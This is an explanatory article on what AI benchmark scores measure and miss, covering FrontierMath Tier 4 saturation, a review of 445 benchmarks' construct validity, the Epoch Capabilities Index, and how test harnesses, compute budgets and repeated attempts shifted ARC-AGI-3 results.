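# What benchmarks miss in the capabilities of frontier AI models

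## How a benchmark score is made and what it can leave out

An artificial intelligence (AI) benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a fixed scoring rule, which people use to compare models. These are mostly large language models, which are programs trained on huge amounts of text that respond to instructions with prose, computer code or a series of actions. Developers publish benchmark scores when they release a model, and people who decide on funding, regulation and safety work use those scores to judge how fast AI is advancing. A score is usually a single percentage. It depends on many human choices, and it does not reflect some kinds of improvement.

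### From task to score

FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of research-level mathematics problems, is a useful example because Epoch AI, the research group that runs it, publishes almost every step of the process. The first step is choosing the tasks. Professors and postdoctoral researchers wrote most of the problems, according to the Chinese technology outlet 量子位 (QbitAI), in *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4* (2026). Each author spent some weeks on a small research project, then reduced the result to a question whose answer a program can check.

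The model works on the problem within a test setup (also called a harness or scaffold), which consists of the prompts, tools, memory and budget it has during the test. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* reproduces the whole prompt. The model may reason at length and run Python code, 30 seconds at a time. It may use at most a million tokens, the word fragments that models read and write, and must submit an answer once it reaches 660,000. Only the answer is graded, a short Python function that returns, for example, a whole number. The grader, meaning whatever determines whether an answer is good, is a program here. It gives one point for the right value and none for a wrong value or no answer. The score is the average of these points. Epoch AI keeps 41 of the 43 problems private and reports results on those, so each problem is worth about 2.4 percentage points.

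This kind of grading needs an answer key. An open-ended task, such as writing a short story, has no key because many answers of differing quality are acceptable. A person can still grade it by pairwise comparison, which means reading two stories and choosing the better one, or with a rubric, a written list of points to mark against. A rubric for a summary of a drug trial might give one point for naming the main side effect. Testers who want to use fewer human graders use an LLM judge, a language model that grades the output of other models. SimpleQA, a test of factual questions, uses one, and Epoch AI warns in a guide to running benchmarks that the choice of judge can substantially affect the score.

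The test setup can also change a score, though not on every benchmark. On GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 multiple-choice science questions, Epoch AI's staff tried different prompts and sampling settings on one model and got averages between 74% and 80%, a spread that chance could explain. On SWE-bench Verified, where a model repairs faults in real software, changing only the scaffold moved GPT-5's score by up to 11% and Kimi K2 Thinking's by up to 15%. Hardware matters too. Engineers at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, ran the coding test Terminal-Bench 2.0 under six allocations of computing resources, because a momentary spike in memory use can kill a run that would otherwise have succeeded.

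Elicitation is the effort testers make to get a model's best performance. An essay from early 2025, *Don't over-update on FrontierMath results*, describes a roughly threefold gap between two scores for the same model. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, reported that its o3-mini solved over 32% of FrontierMath, while Epoch AI got 11% with its own setup. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* lists a stronger scaffold, more computing time per problem and a different subset of the problems as possible reasons for such gaps, but does not settle on one.

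The ability a test is meant to measure is its construct. Tier 4's construct is research-level mathematics, and its score is the share of 41 final answers that match a key. Construct validity is the degree to which a score reflects the construct and supports the claims people make from it. A written driving exam has good validity as a test of road signs but very little as a test of parking. One group of researchers has examined 445 AI benchmarks to see how often they measure what their names suggest.

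### Why cheap scoring and easy training go together

To run hundreds of tasks on every new model without paying people to read the results, a laboratory needs tasks that are precisely specified, automatically graded, short, and low in cost. If a task is not precisely specified, the grader will reject sensible answers to a different reading of the question. Length and cost matter because the laboratory pays to run every task on every model. Epoch AI's *RIP Classic Reasoning Benchmarks. What's Next?* (2026) describes the design that grew out of these requirements, in which tasks are text-only, are easy to grade, take a human expert a few hours, and are still done better by experts than by models. It calls this design obsolete and advises test makers to give up at least one of these features.

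These traits also make tasks good training material. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task many times, a program marks the attempts, and the training procedure adjusts the model towards whatever earned marks. This also requires a clear task, automatic marking and a low price per attempt. Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues (2026), in *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities*, observe that leading platforms for running benchmarks, such as Harbor, are now also platforms for training. Training on similar tasks can raise a model's score even if the developer has never seen the test questions. In their medical example, a model that always guesses gains marks on multiple-choice questions but becomes worse at supporting a clinician's decisions. The slang term for putting scores ahead of the abilities they are meant to measure is "benchmaxxing".

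Models' gains in skill extend beyond the material they practised on. Epoch AI's *9 big questions benchmarks can help answer* (2026) reports that models have improved at puzzles from an undisclosed game on which developers are unlikely to have trained them, and that on MirrorCode, a test of rebuilding whole programs, they do nearly as well in rare programming languages as in common ones. Scores on quite different benchmarks also tend to rise together. How far the gains extend to work that is hard to check remains an open question, and benchmarks made up of easily checked tasks are poorly suited to answering it.

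### Saturation: the case of FrontierMath Tier 4

A benchmark is saturated when the best models score so high on it that it no longer separates them. Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, turned the idea into a number between 0 and 1:

S = exp(−R²), with R = (s₁ − s₅) / SE

Here s₁ and s₅ are the best and fifth-best scores, and SE is the standard error of the gap between them, an estimate of how large a gap chance alone would produce. If the top five scores are equal, R is 0 and S is 1. Of the 60 benchmarks examined, 29 had an S of 0.7 or more. Keeping the questions secret made no visible difference, but the evidence is weak because only four of the 60 benchmarks were private. Benchmarks with larger test sets tended to have a lower S.

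FrontierMath Tier 4 is private and small. When it opened on 11 July 2025, the best score was about 5%, according to 量子位. Five days later, Wolf (2025), in *FrontierMath benchmark shows AI struggling with advanced mathematics*, gave 6.3% for OpenAI's o4-mini and 0% for most other leading models. The two top scores differ by less than one problem. Epoch AI had written that some of the problems might remain unsolved by AI for decades. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* later reported 38% for GPT-5.4 Pro. In September 2026, fourteen months after the tier opened, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reported 97.6% for its new model, which corresponds to 40 correct answers out of 41. Astra also solved the last problem that no AI had solved before, and Epoch AI called the tier saturated.

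The test also changed during this period. OpenAI found more errors in it than anyone expected, and Epoch AI ran an audit in which two AI models flagged suspect problems and mathematicians checked them. The revised version of June 2026 addressed errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems. In Tier 4, it corrected 12 of the 50 problems and dropped 7. A correct solution to a flawed problem can be marked wrong, so some of the rise in the score may come from repairs to the test. Repairs cannot explain most of it, because they affected 38% of the Tier 4 problems and the score rose by more than 90 points.

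OpenAI's announcement gives Tier 4 scores for five models: 97.6%, 87.8%, 87.8%, 83.0% and 73.2%. For these scores, the saturation formula of Akhtar and colleagues, which uses the square root of the number of tasks in the standard error, gives an S of about 0.18, in the range they label "low". The scores still separate Astra, at the top, from Claude Opus 5, in fifth place, but even a far stronger successor to Astra could solve only one more problem. A difference of one problem is within the ordinary noise of reporting. 量子位 gives Claude Fable 5 a score of 90.2%, exactly one problem more than the 87.8% OpenAI gives it.

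### Errors in both directions

A score overstates ability when a model reaches the answer marked correct without using the ability being tested. The best-known way this happens is contamination, where the training data contains test questions or close copies of them and the model recalls the answers instead of working them out. Contamination is a concern for FrontierMath because OpenAI paid for the benchmark and has access to many of the problems, including 28 of the 48 private ones in the original Tier 4. But GPT-5.4 Pro solved 25% of those 28 and 55% of the 20 that Epoch AI had held back. The difference is not statistically significant, and a leak would be expected to raise the score on the problems OpenAI had access to, not lower it.

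Shortcuts are a better-documented problem in this case. Grading against an answer key gives a correct answer the same credit however the model reached it. GPT-5.4 apparently solved one Tier 4 problem by using a 2011 preprint that let it bypass the intended work. The few solutions that models found at the tier's launch relied on correct assumptions that the models had not properly justified. Jay Pantone, the mathematician who wrote the last problem to be solved, said that earlier AI systems had looked for numerical shortcuts, whereas Astra's solution was close to his own.

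A score understates a model's ability when the model loses points for reasons other than a lack of ability. In January 2026, Epoch AI found a fault in its grader for one Tier 4 problem and re-marked old answers to credit the models that had been right. Computer agents, which are models that carry out tasks through software, fail web tasks because they run into a CAPTCHA, a puzzle that websites use to keep programs out. When a company that hosts a model rejects a request because of heavy traffic, a tester may count the failed request as a wrong answer. Grading sometimes requires a second, larger task, such as translating a proof into Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check proofs. One OpenAI model settled a well-known conjecture of the mathematician Paul Erdős in an 18-page proof, and the later Lean version was 1.2 million lines long.

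### What can escape a score

Benchmarks miss some improvements even when nobody has made a mistake. The clearest example is improvement in the quality of open-ended work. First Proof (2026), a project that tests AI on research mathematics, brought thirty experts together in October 2026 to mark full written proofs for correctness, exposition and credit to earlier work. GPT-6 Astra got seven of ten problems right, but only four of its ten solutions had adequate citations, and the experts found the AI systems' exposition generally weak. A grader that checks only the final answer can't detect these weaknesses or any progress on them, so a model could learn to write proofs that mathematicians enjoy reading without any change in its FrontierMath score.

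Benchmarks also miss judgement on unclear tasks, because task writers try to remove every ambiguity that would call for it. OpenAI says that Astra is better than earlier models at making the right call when instructions leave room for interpretation. It fills routine gaps from context and asks a question when the answer could change the outcome. OpenAI supports this claim with examples but no score. This is weak evidence because it comes from the seller, but a test with one correct reading per question probably could not have provided anything stronger.

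A saturated test also cannot measure gains above its ceiling. The usual remedy is a harder test, and Epoch AI built one from 68 Erdős problems that nobody had solved as of August 2026. *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) describes the first run, in which five models had one attempt at each problem, with $300 and 72 hours per attempt. Astra solved two problems. The other four models solved none, so the test could not rank them, though Tier 4 had clearly separated some of them.

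The same problems also show how a score can leave out successes that need a large budget. Epoch AI's staff made further attempts with Astra, using varied setups and more money per attempt, and brought the total to five problems solved. Every solution to the three additional problems cost between $363 and $1,384, so the benchmark's spending limit would have cut off each of those runs. All the attempts together cost over $220,000, against roughly $20,000 for the official run. Epoch AI still reports Astra's score as 3%, with good reason. *FrontierMath Erdős*, by Adamczewski and Bloom, argues that announced solutions to open problems fall short of a systematic study, and its benchmark gives every model the same problems and the same budget. Without those conditions, nobody knows how many failures lie behind a success. But someone who wants early warning needs to know what a model can do however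 much is spent, and a score from a fixed budget doesn't measure that. Kapoor and colleagues therefore want to supplement benchmarks with open-world evaluations, in which researchers set one or a few long tasks in a real setting and study the record of what the model did.

An average score does not measure variety, because the grader marks each output by itself. If a model is asked for a hundred short stories, a hundred near-copies of one good story will earn the same average as a hundred equally good stories with nothing in common. Anyone who read ten of the near-copies in a row would notice the sameness, but no mark can record it because each mark applies to only one story.

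## A review of 445 benchmarks: do tests measure what they name?

Most benchmarks are less thoroughly documented than FrontierMath, and the main account of what they measure is the paper that introduced them. For *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) assembled 29 experts to read 445 such papers and record what each benchmark was meant to measure, how it did so and what its makers concluded. Nearly every paper had at least one weakness. In a short summary of the review, *Measuring what matters*, Bean, Hafner and colleagues (2025) note that the European Union's AI Act calls for risk assessments that draw on benchmarks. Weak tests can therefore affect regulation as well as research.

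### How the reviewers chose and coded the papers

The search began with 46,114 papers from six leading conferences on machine learning and language processing, published between 2018 and 2024. Of these, 2,189 had the word "benchmark" and either "LLM" or "language model" in the title or abstract. GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, screened these for relevance and left 522. The 29 experts, each working on papers in their own field, then removed another 77. To be included, a paper had to introduce a new benchmark or substantially change an old one, report how language models did on it, and test the models' abilities rather than properties such as speed.

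The reviewers answered a fixed list of questions about each benchmark's construct, tasks, scoring and claims. For GSM8K, the construct is multi-step mathematical reasoning, the tasks are grade-school word problems, and an answer counts as correct only if it exactly matches the key. The list builds on a definition by Raji, Bender and colleagues. In their 2021 paper, *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark*, they objected to treating a few popular data sets as tests of general ability, because no finite set of tasks can represent everything a general system might do. Raji is also a co-author of the review.

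Many of the questions called for judgement. Reviewers coded a random sample of 46 papers twice, and agreement between the two readings averaged 0.52 after correcting for chance, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what guessing would produce. That is moderate, so the review's percentages are better read as approximate.

### What they found

Definitions were a common weakness. Of the 445 papers, 78.2% defined what they meant to measure. The reviewers considered 52.2% of those definitions widely agreed and 47.8% contested, as with "harmlessness", so only about 41% of all the benchmarks had a widely agreed definition. Without a definition of reasoning, for example, it is hard to show that a reasoning benchmark measures something else.

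Many test makers also used whatever tasks were at hand, which is called convenience sampling. The review's results section reports that 12.3% of the benchmarks did this exclusively and another 27.0% did it in part, though its recommendations give 27.0% as the total. A benchmark built from questions in AIME, an American mathematics competition, is a poor test of how a model handles large numbers, because contestants may not use calculators and the questions are written to keep the arithmetic easy. Only 17.1% of the benchmarks used any random sampling. Fewer than 10% used complete real-life tasks, while 28.5% used only invented ones, such as questions about what the characters in a fictional conversation believe.

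Scoring was narrow too. Exact matching against a key was at least part of the scoring in 81.3% of the benchmarks and the only method in 40.7%. Far fewer used graders that can handle open-ended work. LLM judges did at least some of the scoring in 17.1% of the benchmarks, while 13.0% used human ratings and 1.8% used human ratings alone. About a fifth of the benchmarks required answers in a particular format, so a model could lose the point for a correct answer in the wrong format.

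Only 16.0% of the papers used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare models. If two models score 70% and 74% on a 100-question test and their errors are independent, the standard error of the gap is about six points, so a four-point lead could easily be due to chance. A table showing only the two scores would still make the second model look better. Only 53.4% of the papers offered any evidence that their benchmark measured what it was supposed to.

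These shares describe academic benchmarks up to 2024. The review leaves out tests that companies release without formal peer review, and it gives an obscure benchmark the same weight as one that every laboratory reports. Its results therefore don't show what proportion of the scores in a typical model announcement are sound.

Bean and colleagues think the problems are fixable. So does Moritz Hardt, the author of a new book on benchmarks, who considers the tests fundamentally broken in their present form, according to Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026). The review makes eight recommendations to test makers:

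1. Define the construct precisely, state what the definition leaves out, and measure its parts separately.
2. Measure only the construct. If the test demands a strict answer format, check separately whether models can follow it.
3. Choose tasks that represent the whole range of the ability, for example by random sampling.
4. When reusing an older data set, explain its limits and compare results on the old and new versions.
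5. Prepare for contamination by checking for it and holding some questions back.
6. Report the sample size and the uncertainty, and use statistics to compare models.
7. Study the errors. If models fail for reasons unrelated to the construct, the test may need changing.
8. Justify the test's validity, from the definition through the tasks and scoring to the claims, and connect it to real uses.

The review applies its list to GSM8K, which does well on several points. Its makers wrote new problems and checked them with human annotators. But they did no error analysis, and later researchers found that models did significantly worse on newly written questions of the same kind, a likely sign of contamination. Bean and colleagues conclude that GSM8K is a generally valid test of grade-school mathematics problems, but they are more cautious about treating it as evidence of "logical reasoning".

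### Coverage and agreement

Transformer's *When high scores don't mean high intelligence* explains that psychologists developed the idea of construct validity for traits that nobody can observe directly, such as extroversion. They also divided it into more specific questions, two of which are especially useful for benchmarks.

Content validity is how fully a test covers the important parts of its construct. A poetry benchmark without any haiku has poor content validity for someone who wants a model to write haiku. The Oxford Internet Institute's *Study identifies weaknesses in how AI systems are evaluated* similarly points out that a model may pass a medical exam, but exams are only a small part of what doctors do.

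Convergent validity is the degree to which tests of the same construct agree. If two benchmarks both measure reasoning, they should rank the same models in roughly the same order.

Checking either property by hand means reading thousands of questions. *BenchBrowser* (Diddee, Yauney and colleagues, 2026) describes a search tool built to make this faster. A user enters a purpose, such as writing a function in the programming language Go. A language model writes sample questions for that purpose, and the tool searches about 70,000 real benchmark questions for similar ones. An LLM judge then discards clearly off-topic results.

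To test content validity, the researchers took 20 broad skills and varied one detail of each in six ways. For "write a function in Python", the judge found 86.7% of the retrieved questions relevant, compared with 28.6% for Java and 10.0% for Go. For stories, the figures were 75.9% for fantasy and 51.7% for historical fiction. A high score for "coding" may therefore mostly reflect ability in Python. An older search method that matches words gave the same pattern, which suggests the gaps are in the benchmarks rather than the tool.

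The judge's ratings are only rough, though. Ten practitioners made 4,260 relevance judgements as a check, and they often disagreed with each other about whether a question was relevant or only partly relevant. On one group of queries, the judge's ratings were much higher than theirs, averaging 0.88 against 0.58. The gap between Python and Go is large enough to remain despite a good deal of such error, but the gap between fantasy and historical fiction is less certain.

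For convergent validity, the researchers ranked eight models twice, once on an established benchmark for a skill and once on the questions their tool had retrieved for it. They compared the rankings with Kendall's τ:

τ = (pairs in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) / all pairs

Eight models form 28 pairs. If the two rankings agree on 21 pairs and disagree on 7, τ is 0.5. It ranges from −1 for reversed rankings to 1 for identical ones. Rankings based on a few questions are unstable, so the researchers also measured how closely the ranking from an equally small sample of the established benchmark matched the ranking from the full benchmark. They treated disagreement as a problem only when it was larger than this sampling would produce.

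Some skills passed this check, but for others the ranking of the models partly reversed. The top models on multiple-choice questions about Hinduism could fall almost to the bottom when the task was to complete a text on the subject. The benchmarks for "solving puzzles" include tasks that have little in common except the word "puzzle". In one, the model has to count the objects in a row that are not gold. In another, it has to respond to a request for help from someone who has never done a crossword.

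A user can't tell from a disagreement like this which test to trust. Both may be sound tests of different abilities that share a name. Some of the disagreement may also come from poor matches, because the analysis included sets of questions that human raters had, on average, found only partly relevant.

### The case for benchmarks: one scale for many tests

The best defence of benchmarks is that there are so many of them. One mathematics test may contain wrong answers and another may have leaked into training data, but if the faults differ, combining the scores should cancel much of the distortion. Because scores on different tests tend to rise together, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, could put models and benchmarks on a single scale. Epoch AI publishes a regularly updated version called the Epoch Capabilities Index. The method predicts the score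 of model *m* on benchmark *b* as follows:

score(m, b) = σ(α_b × (C_m − D_b)), with σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

Here C_m is the model's capability and D_b is the benchmark's difficulty. The slope, α_b, sets how sharply scores on that benchmark rise with capability. The function σ is an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a score between 0 and 100%. When capability equals difficulty, the predicted score is 50%.

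An example shows how this links models that never took the same test. Suppose an old model scored 50% on an easy test and a new model scored 50% on a hard one. Those scores alone can't rank the two models, but a third model took both tests, scoring 82% on the easy one and 18% on the hard one. If both tests have a slope of 2, the third model's capability is 0.75 above the easy test's difficulty, because σ(2 × 0.75) is 0.82, and by the same calculation 0.75 below the hard test's difficulty. The hard test is therefore 1.5 units more difficult, and the new model is 1.5 units more capable than the old one. The formula predicts that the new model would score about 95% on the easy test.

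Ho and colleagues estimated all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together, choosing the values that brought the predicted scores closest to the real ones. They used 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. The estimated capability was 1.60 for GPT-4, from March 2023, and 2.65 for GPT-5. The best models gained about 0.55 units a year.

The formula is simple but fits well, accounting for an average of 81% of the variation on benchmarks with more than 40 scores. The capability estimates also track the time horizon, a measure built in a different way. A model's time horizon is the length of the tasks it can complete at a given success rate, measured by how long they take people. A single number per model would not work this well if benchmark scores were mostly noise and leaked answers.

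That supports using benchmarks to track overall progress on the kinds of tasks they contain, but not necessarily on other abilities. Suppose two models are identical except that one writes much better fiction. If the index includes no test of fiction writing, both get the same scores and the same capability estimate. The index might still help predict the quality of a model's fiction, if that quality usually rises along with mathematics and coding. To find out, someone would have to judge the fiction of many models.

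A single index score also doesn't show how a model's results vary across the tests in the index. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than the formula predicted on the coding test SWE-bench Verified. On GeoBench, which involves images, several Claude models did worse than predicted and Google's Gemini models did better. A separate analysis of nearly the same data found a second pattern in the scores, which its author called "Claudiness" and which combines strong coding with weaker vision and mathematics.

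The results also depend on which tests are included. Ho and colleagues acknowledge that their collection probably leans towards mathematics and reasoning, and that benchmarks often lack realism. Their method also counts each benchmark separately, so splitting one test into two similar halves would roughly double its influence without adding information. Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra shared the top of the index in October 2026, with 169 points on its current, rescaled version. They also report that no model Epoch AI tested could reliably meet the organisation's standards for its own staff's work.

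### Why the size of a gap is hard to interpret

A capability score of 2.65 has meaning only relative to the scale's zero point and unit. Ho and colleagues set zero at the difficulty of WinoGrande, an older test of working out what a pronoun refers to, and set the unit by fixing that test's slope at 1. Another zero point or unit would fit the data equally well, so the choice is harmless, much like choosing between Celsius and Fahrenheit.

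A more serious objection is that even the relative sizes of the gaps depend on a choice. Take the fitted values and replace every capability C with e^C and every difficulty D with e^D. Then rewrite the formula to match:

score = 1 / (1 + (D′ / C′)^α), where C′ = e^C and D′ = e^D

This version predicts the same score for every model on every test, so no benchmark result can show which scale is right. On the original scale, GPT-4.5 is 0.49 units above GPT-4, and GPT-5 is 0.56 units above GPT-4.5, so the two steps are nearly equal. On the new scale, the steps are about 3.1 and 6.1, so the second is almost twice the first. Steady progress of 0.55 units a year on the original scale becomes growth of 73% a year on the new one.

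The models rank in the same order on both scales, so the objection doesn't affect rankings, but it does weaken claims about how fast models improve. Ho and colleagues found that, on their scale, the best models' capabilities rose 1.95 times as fast after April 2024 as before. That change could be larger, smaller or absent on another scale that fits the scores just as well.

Ordinary percentages have the same problem. If 60 of the 300 problems on a mathematics test can be solved with one technique, a model that learns it gains 20 points. If the test had included only six such problems, the model would have gained two. Adding more benchmarks may not correct this, because test makers tend to favour similar kinds of tasks. Hours of human work and money earned are easier to interpret, since an hour or a dollar means something outside the test. For this reason, Ho and colleagues offer a way to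 convert capability to time horizon, although they call such interpretations fairly speculative.

### Ability or size?

Scores can also rise together for a reason that has little to do with any particular ability. If a school tested pupils aged six to sixteen in reading, arithmetic and running, the scores would rise together because older children do better at all three, not because running measures reading. In the master's thesis *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, Kearns (2026), one of the review's authors, argues that model size has a similar effect. Larger models do better on almost everything, so a statistical method meant to identify the ability behind the scores may mostly detect model size.

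The thesis combines two existing approaches. Social scientists look for hidden abilities that explain many test results, but their statistical models leave out the AI model's size. Computer scientists predict performance from size, or from a summary of benchmark scores that stands in for it, but leave out measurement error. In Kearns's statistical model, size contributes to several abilities, which produce the scores, with some error. It fitted results from the OpenLLM Leaderboard, a public collection of model scores, better than the social scientists' approach and removed a dominant factor that seemed to stand for size. It also predicted scores on unfamiliar benchmarks more accurately than the computer scientists' approach.

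This makes simple agreement between tests weaker evidence of convergent validity. Two benchmarks may rank models alike because large models do better on both, even if the benchmarks test different things. The problem is less serious for the Epoch Capabilities Index, which aims to measure overall capability rather than separate one ability from another. But checking whether a mathematics benchmark measures mathematics requires separating mathematical ability from other abilities.

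### Grading the benchmarks themselves

Someone has to inspect a benchmark to find out whether its answer key is sound and its instructions are clear, because this cannot be determined with a statistical model. In October 2026, Epoch AI launched Benchmark Reviews, an auditing initiative that Stewart (2026) says in *The Epoch Brief* should become a consistent source of information on benchmark quality.

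Mantell and Stewart report that by 23 October Epoch AI had graded four more benchmarks, one as "Verified" and three as "Flawed". It had too little information to grade another four. Eight benchmarks are too few to show how common flaws are, and these may not be typical, but being unable to grade half of them is still a poor result. Epoch AI also has a stake in the subject, since it makes its own benchmarks and uses other people's in its index.

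A benchmark could earn a good grade and still not suit a particular purpose. For example, a test of Python functions may have clear questions, correct answers and careful statistics but be poor evidence of how well a model writes Go.

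## GPT-6.2 Astra on ARC-AGI-3: one model, two scores

In November 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra became the first model to score 100% on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of puzzle games that come without instructions. That test used a setup adapted to OpenAI's models. In the standard setup, which is the same for every company's models, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3%, according to *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026). The benchmark and the scoring rule were the same, so most of the 30-point gap must come from the test conditions.

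### What the games ask

The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the benchmark, describes the games in *ARC-AGI-3* (2026). Each game shows a 64 by 64 grid of coloured cells. Depending on the game, the player can press a few keys, undo a move or click on a cell. Nobody explains what the keys do or how to win, so the player has to find out by acting. Later levels combine rules from earlier ones. The designers left out words, numbers and familiar symbols so that general knowledge is little help. Scores for leading models come from 55 games that the foundation keeps private.

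The score depends on how many actions the model needs compared with people:

level score = (h / a)²

Here a is the model's number of actions on a level, and h is the median among the people who completed it. If h is 10, a model that takes 20 actions gets 25% for that level, and one that takes 100 gets 1%. The rule caps the credit for using fewer actions than people and gives later levels more weight. Reasoning between moves doesn't count as an action, so a model can think for as long as its budget allows.

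A score of 100% is above average human performance. The foundation kept a game only if at least two of its ten testers finished it, and h excludes testers who failed the level. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates that the average tester scored 48% on the public games. When the benchmark opened in March 2026, the best model, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.5% on the private games.

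### What the adapted setup changes

A model plays a game through a long series of requests. In each one, the setup sends the current grid, the model replies with an action, and the setup carries out that action. Before each reply, the model reasons privately, often at length. The standard setup discards this reasoning after every move and keeps only the notes the model writes in its visible reply. In the version OpenAI examined in July 2026, the setup also dropped the oldest messages once the record passed 175,000 characters.

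The adapted setup carries the model's private reasoning over from one move to the next and, when the record grows too long, replaces it with a summary (compaction). Neither change gives the model a hint about any game. OpenAI tried both on an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, which had been working out the game from scratch at every move because it lacked its earlier reasoning. Its score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it wrote about a sixth as many tokens.

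ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* compares the two setups on GPT-6 Astra, the September 2026 predecessor of GPT-6.2 Astra. The comparison covers six levels of reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much the model reasons before replying.

| Reasoning effort | Standard setup: score and cost | Adapted setup: score and cost |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2%, $49,791 | 96.7%, $23,457 |
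| Low | 17.5%, $38,166 | 98.0%, $21,298 |
| Medium | 38.6%, $48,090 | 98.4%, $19,285 |
| High | 54.8%, $40,705 | 99.9%, $18,817 |
| Extra high | 59.3%, $37,317 | 98.4%, $18,147 |
| Maximum | 62.7%, $26,098 | 98.6%, $17,332 |

In the adapted setup, reasoning effort hardly affects Astra's score. Even with effort set to "none", Astra scored 34 points more than its best result in the standard setup, at lower cost. At that setting there should be little private reasoning to keep, so much of the gain probably comes from the better record of earlier play. ARC Prize did not report separate results for the two changes.

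### Which score should count

ARC Prize wants to measure how well a model handles problems that nobody prepared it for. A setup built around the games would partly measure the skill of the engineer who built it. The foundation saw this in early tests, when researchers designed setups after seeing only three of the public games. One setup raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1% on one game but left it at 0% on another.

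That is good evidence against setups tailored to the benchmark, but OpenAI's two settings are general features that it also uses in its own products. Noqta reports that François Chollet, who designed the benchmark, objected to setups custom-made for the test but accepted general settings open to all customers, provided testers report the settings and the cost.

The other argument for the standard setup is that it treats every company alike. ARC Prize gave OpenAI that answer in July, according to The Decoder. But identical conditions can handicap some models more than others. OpenAI trains its models with their private reasoning kept in the conversation, so discarding it may hurt them more than it hurts models that put more of their plans in visible notes. The setup even changes which model comes first. Faisal gives Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 the lead in the standard setup with 81.2%, about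 11 points ahead of GPT-6.2 Astra. ARC Prize's *Results* puts GPT-6.2 Astra ahead, with 100% against 97.72%. That list omits the setups, but Fable's figure is far too high to be its standard score.

The adapted score is better evidence of whether a model can learn an unfamiliar game. The human testers kept their memory from one move to the next, so a model that keeps its reasoning plays under conditions closer to theirs. The standard score measures only how well a model plays when it must write down everything it will need later. It is still useful for comparing models, because the highest adapted scores are now too close to 100% to tell the top models apart.

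Mixing the two kinds of score exaggerates progress. ARC Prize's list shows 7.78% for GPT-5.6 in July 2026 and 99.95% for GPT-6 in September, a rise of 92 points in eight weeks. But the July score comes from the standard setup and the September score from the adapted one. In the standard setup alone, the rise was 55 points. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* criticises OpenAI for announcing an era of artificial general intelligence (AGI) based on the higher score. ARC Prize called the result a major milestone but did not claim that Astra was AGI.

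### Plotting scores against compute

Noam Brown, a researcher at OpenAI, argued in 2026 that single scores increasingly understate the best models, because results depend so heavily on the computing power a model uses during the test. He proposed replacing each score with a curve that shows performance against tokens, cost or elapsed time, according to a summary by Winsome Marketing. For example, two models might both score 60% with a small budget, but 62% and 85% with a larger one. The curves would show this difference, which a table of small-budget scores would miss.

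Brown's example was GPT-5.5. It scored only slightly higher on benchmarks than GPT-5.4, and first reactions were muted, but Brown thought the scores did not reflect what the model could do with a larger budget. *Why Traditional Benchmarks Fail Modern AI Models*, Web Directions' summary of an interview with Brown, adds that a modern model may keep improving over weeks or months of thinking. Few testers can wait that long, so even a curve would usually stop before the model's limit.

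How much a larger budget helps depends on the task. For ExploitBench, a test of offensive cybersecurity, OpenAI published the kind of curves Brown wants. mtslive notes in *OpenAI Learns to Limbo* that GPT-5.5's curve starts to flatten soon after 100,000 output tokens. Brown's claim about GPT-5.5 may still hold on other tasks, but showing that requires a curve for each one.

The choice of horizontal axis also matters. In the standard setup, GPT-6 Astra's highest score came from its cheapest run, probably because a model that reasons more before each move needs fewer moves. Plotting those six results against cost would make it look as though spending more makes the model worse. Costs also go out of date quickly. Roodman (2026) estimates in *The plunging price of thought* that the cost of a given level of performance has fallen about 13-fold a year since 2023. At that rate, a $1,300 result would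 cost $100 a year from now.

ARC Prize has reported budgets since at least 2024, when it tested OpenAI's o3 at two levels of compute (*OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub*, 2024). Its current leaderboard plots score against cost. The plot leaves out other influences on a result, such as human help during long runs.

### Many tries and one answer

Another way to spend a larger budget is to let the model try again. If each try succeeds with probability p, and the tries are independent, the chance of at least one success in k tries is:

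1 − (1 − p)^k

With p = 0.2, a single try fails 80% of the time. Ten tries all fail with probability 0.8^10, or about 11%, so at least one succeeds about 89% of the time.

An average score of 20% doesn't guarantee this improvement. A model with a one-in-five chance on every question will solve about 89% of them at least once in ten tries, but a model that always solves the same fifth and never the rest will stay at 20%. Real models fall between these extremes. In *The Capability Frontier*, Fowler, Smith and colleagues (2026) asked 21 models every question ten times and measured their consistency on a scale where 100% means that, on each question, a model is either always right or always wrong. The models averaged 83%, compared with the 60% that a model with a one-in-five chance on every question would get.

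Picking the best attempt is legitimate when someone using the model could pick it too. A mathematician can run a hundred attempts at a proof in Lean and keep one that Lean accepts, as long as the reported cost includes all hundred attempts. Someone who asks for ten legal memos has no such check and may not know which is sound. Using the benchmark's answer key to choose the best attempt gives a result that this person could not reproduce.

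One ARC-AGI-3 result shows how selection can change what a score measures. In *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, Zeng, Wang and colleagues ran Claude Opus 4.8 on the public games, replayed every game that scored below 80 with Claude Fable 5, and kept the higher score. They disclosed this rule, but a player facing a new game can't see its score, and the kept score doesn't include the actions used in the discarded attempt. Those actions matter because the benchmark is meant to measure how efficiently a player learns a game the first time it plays.

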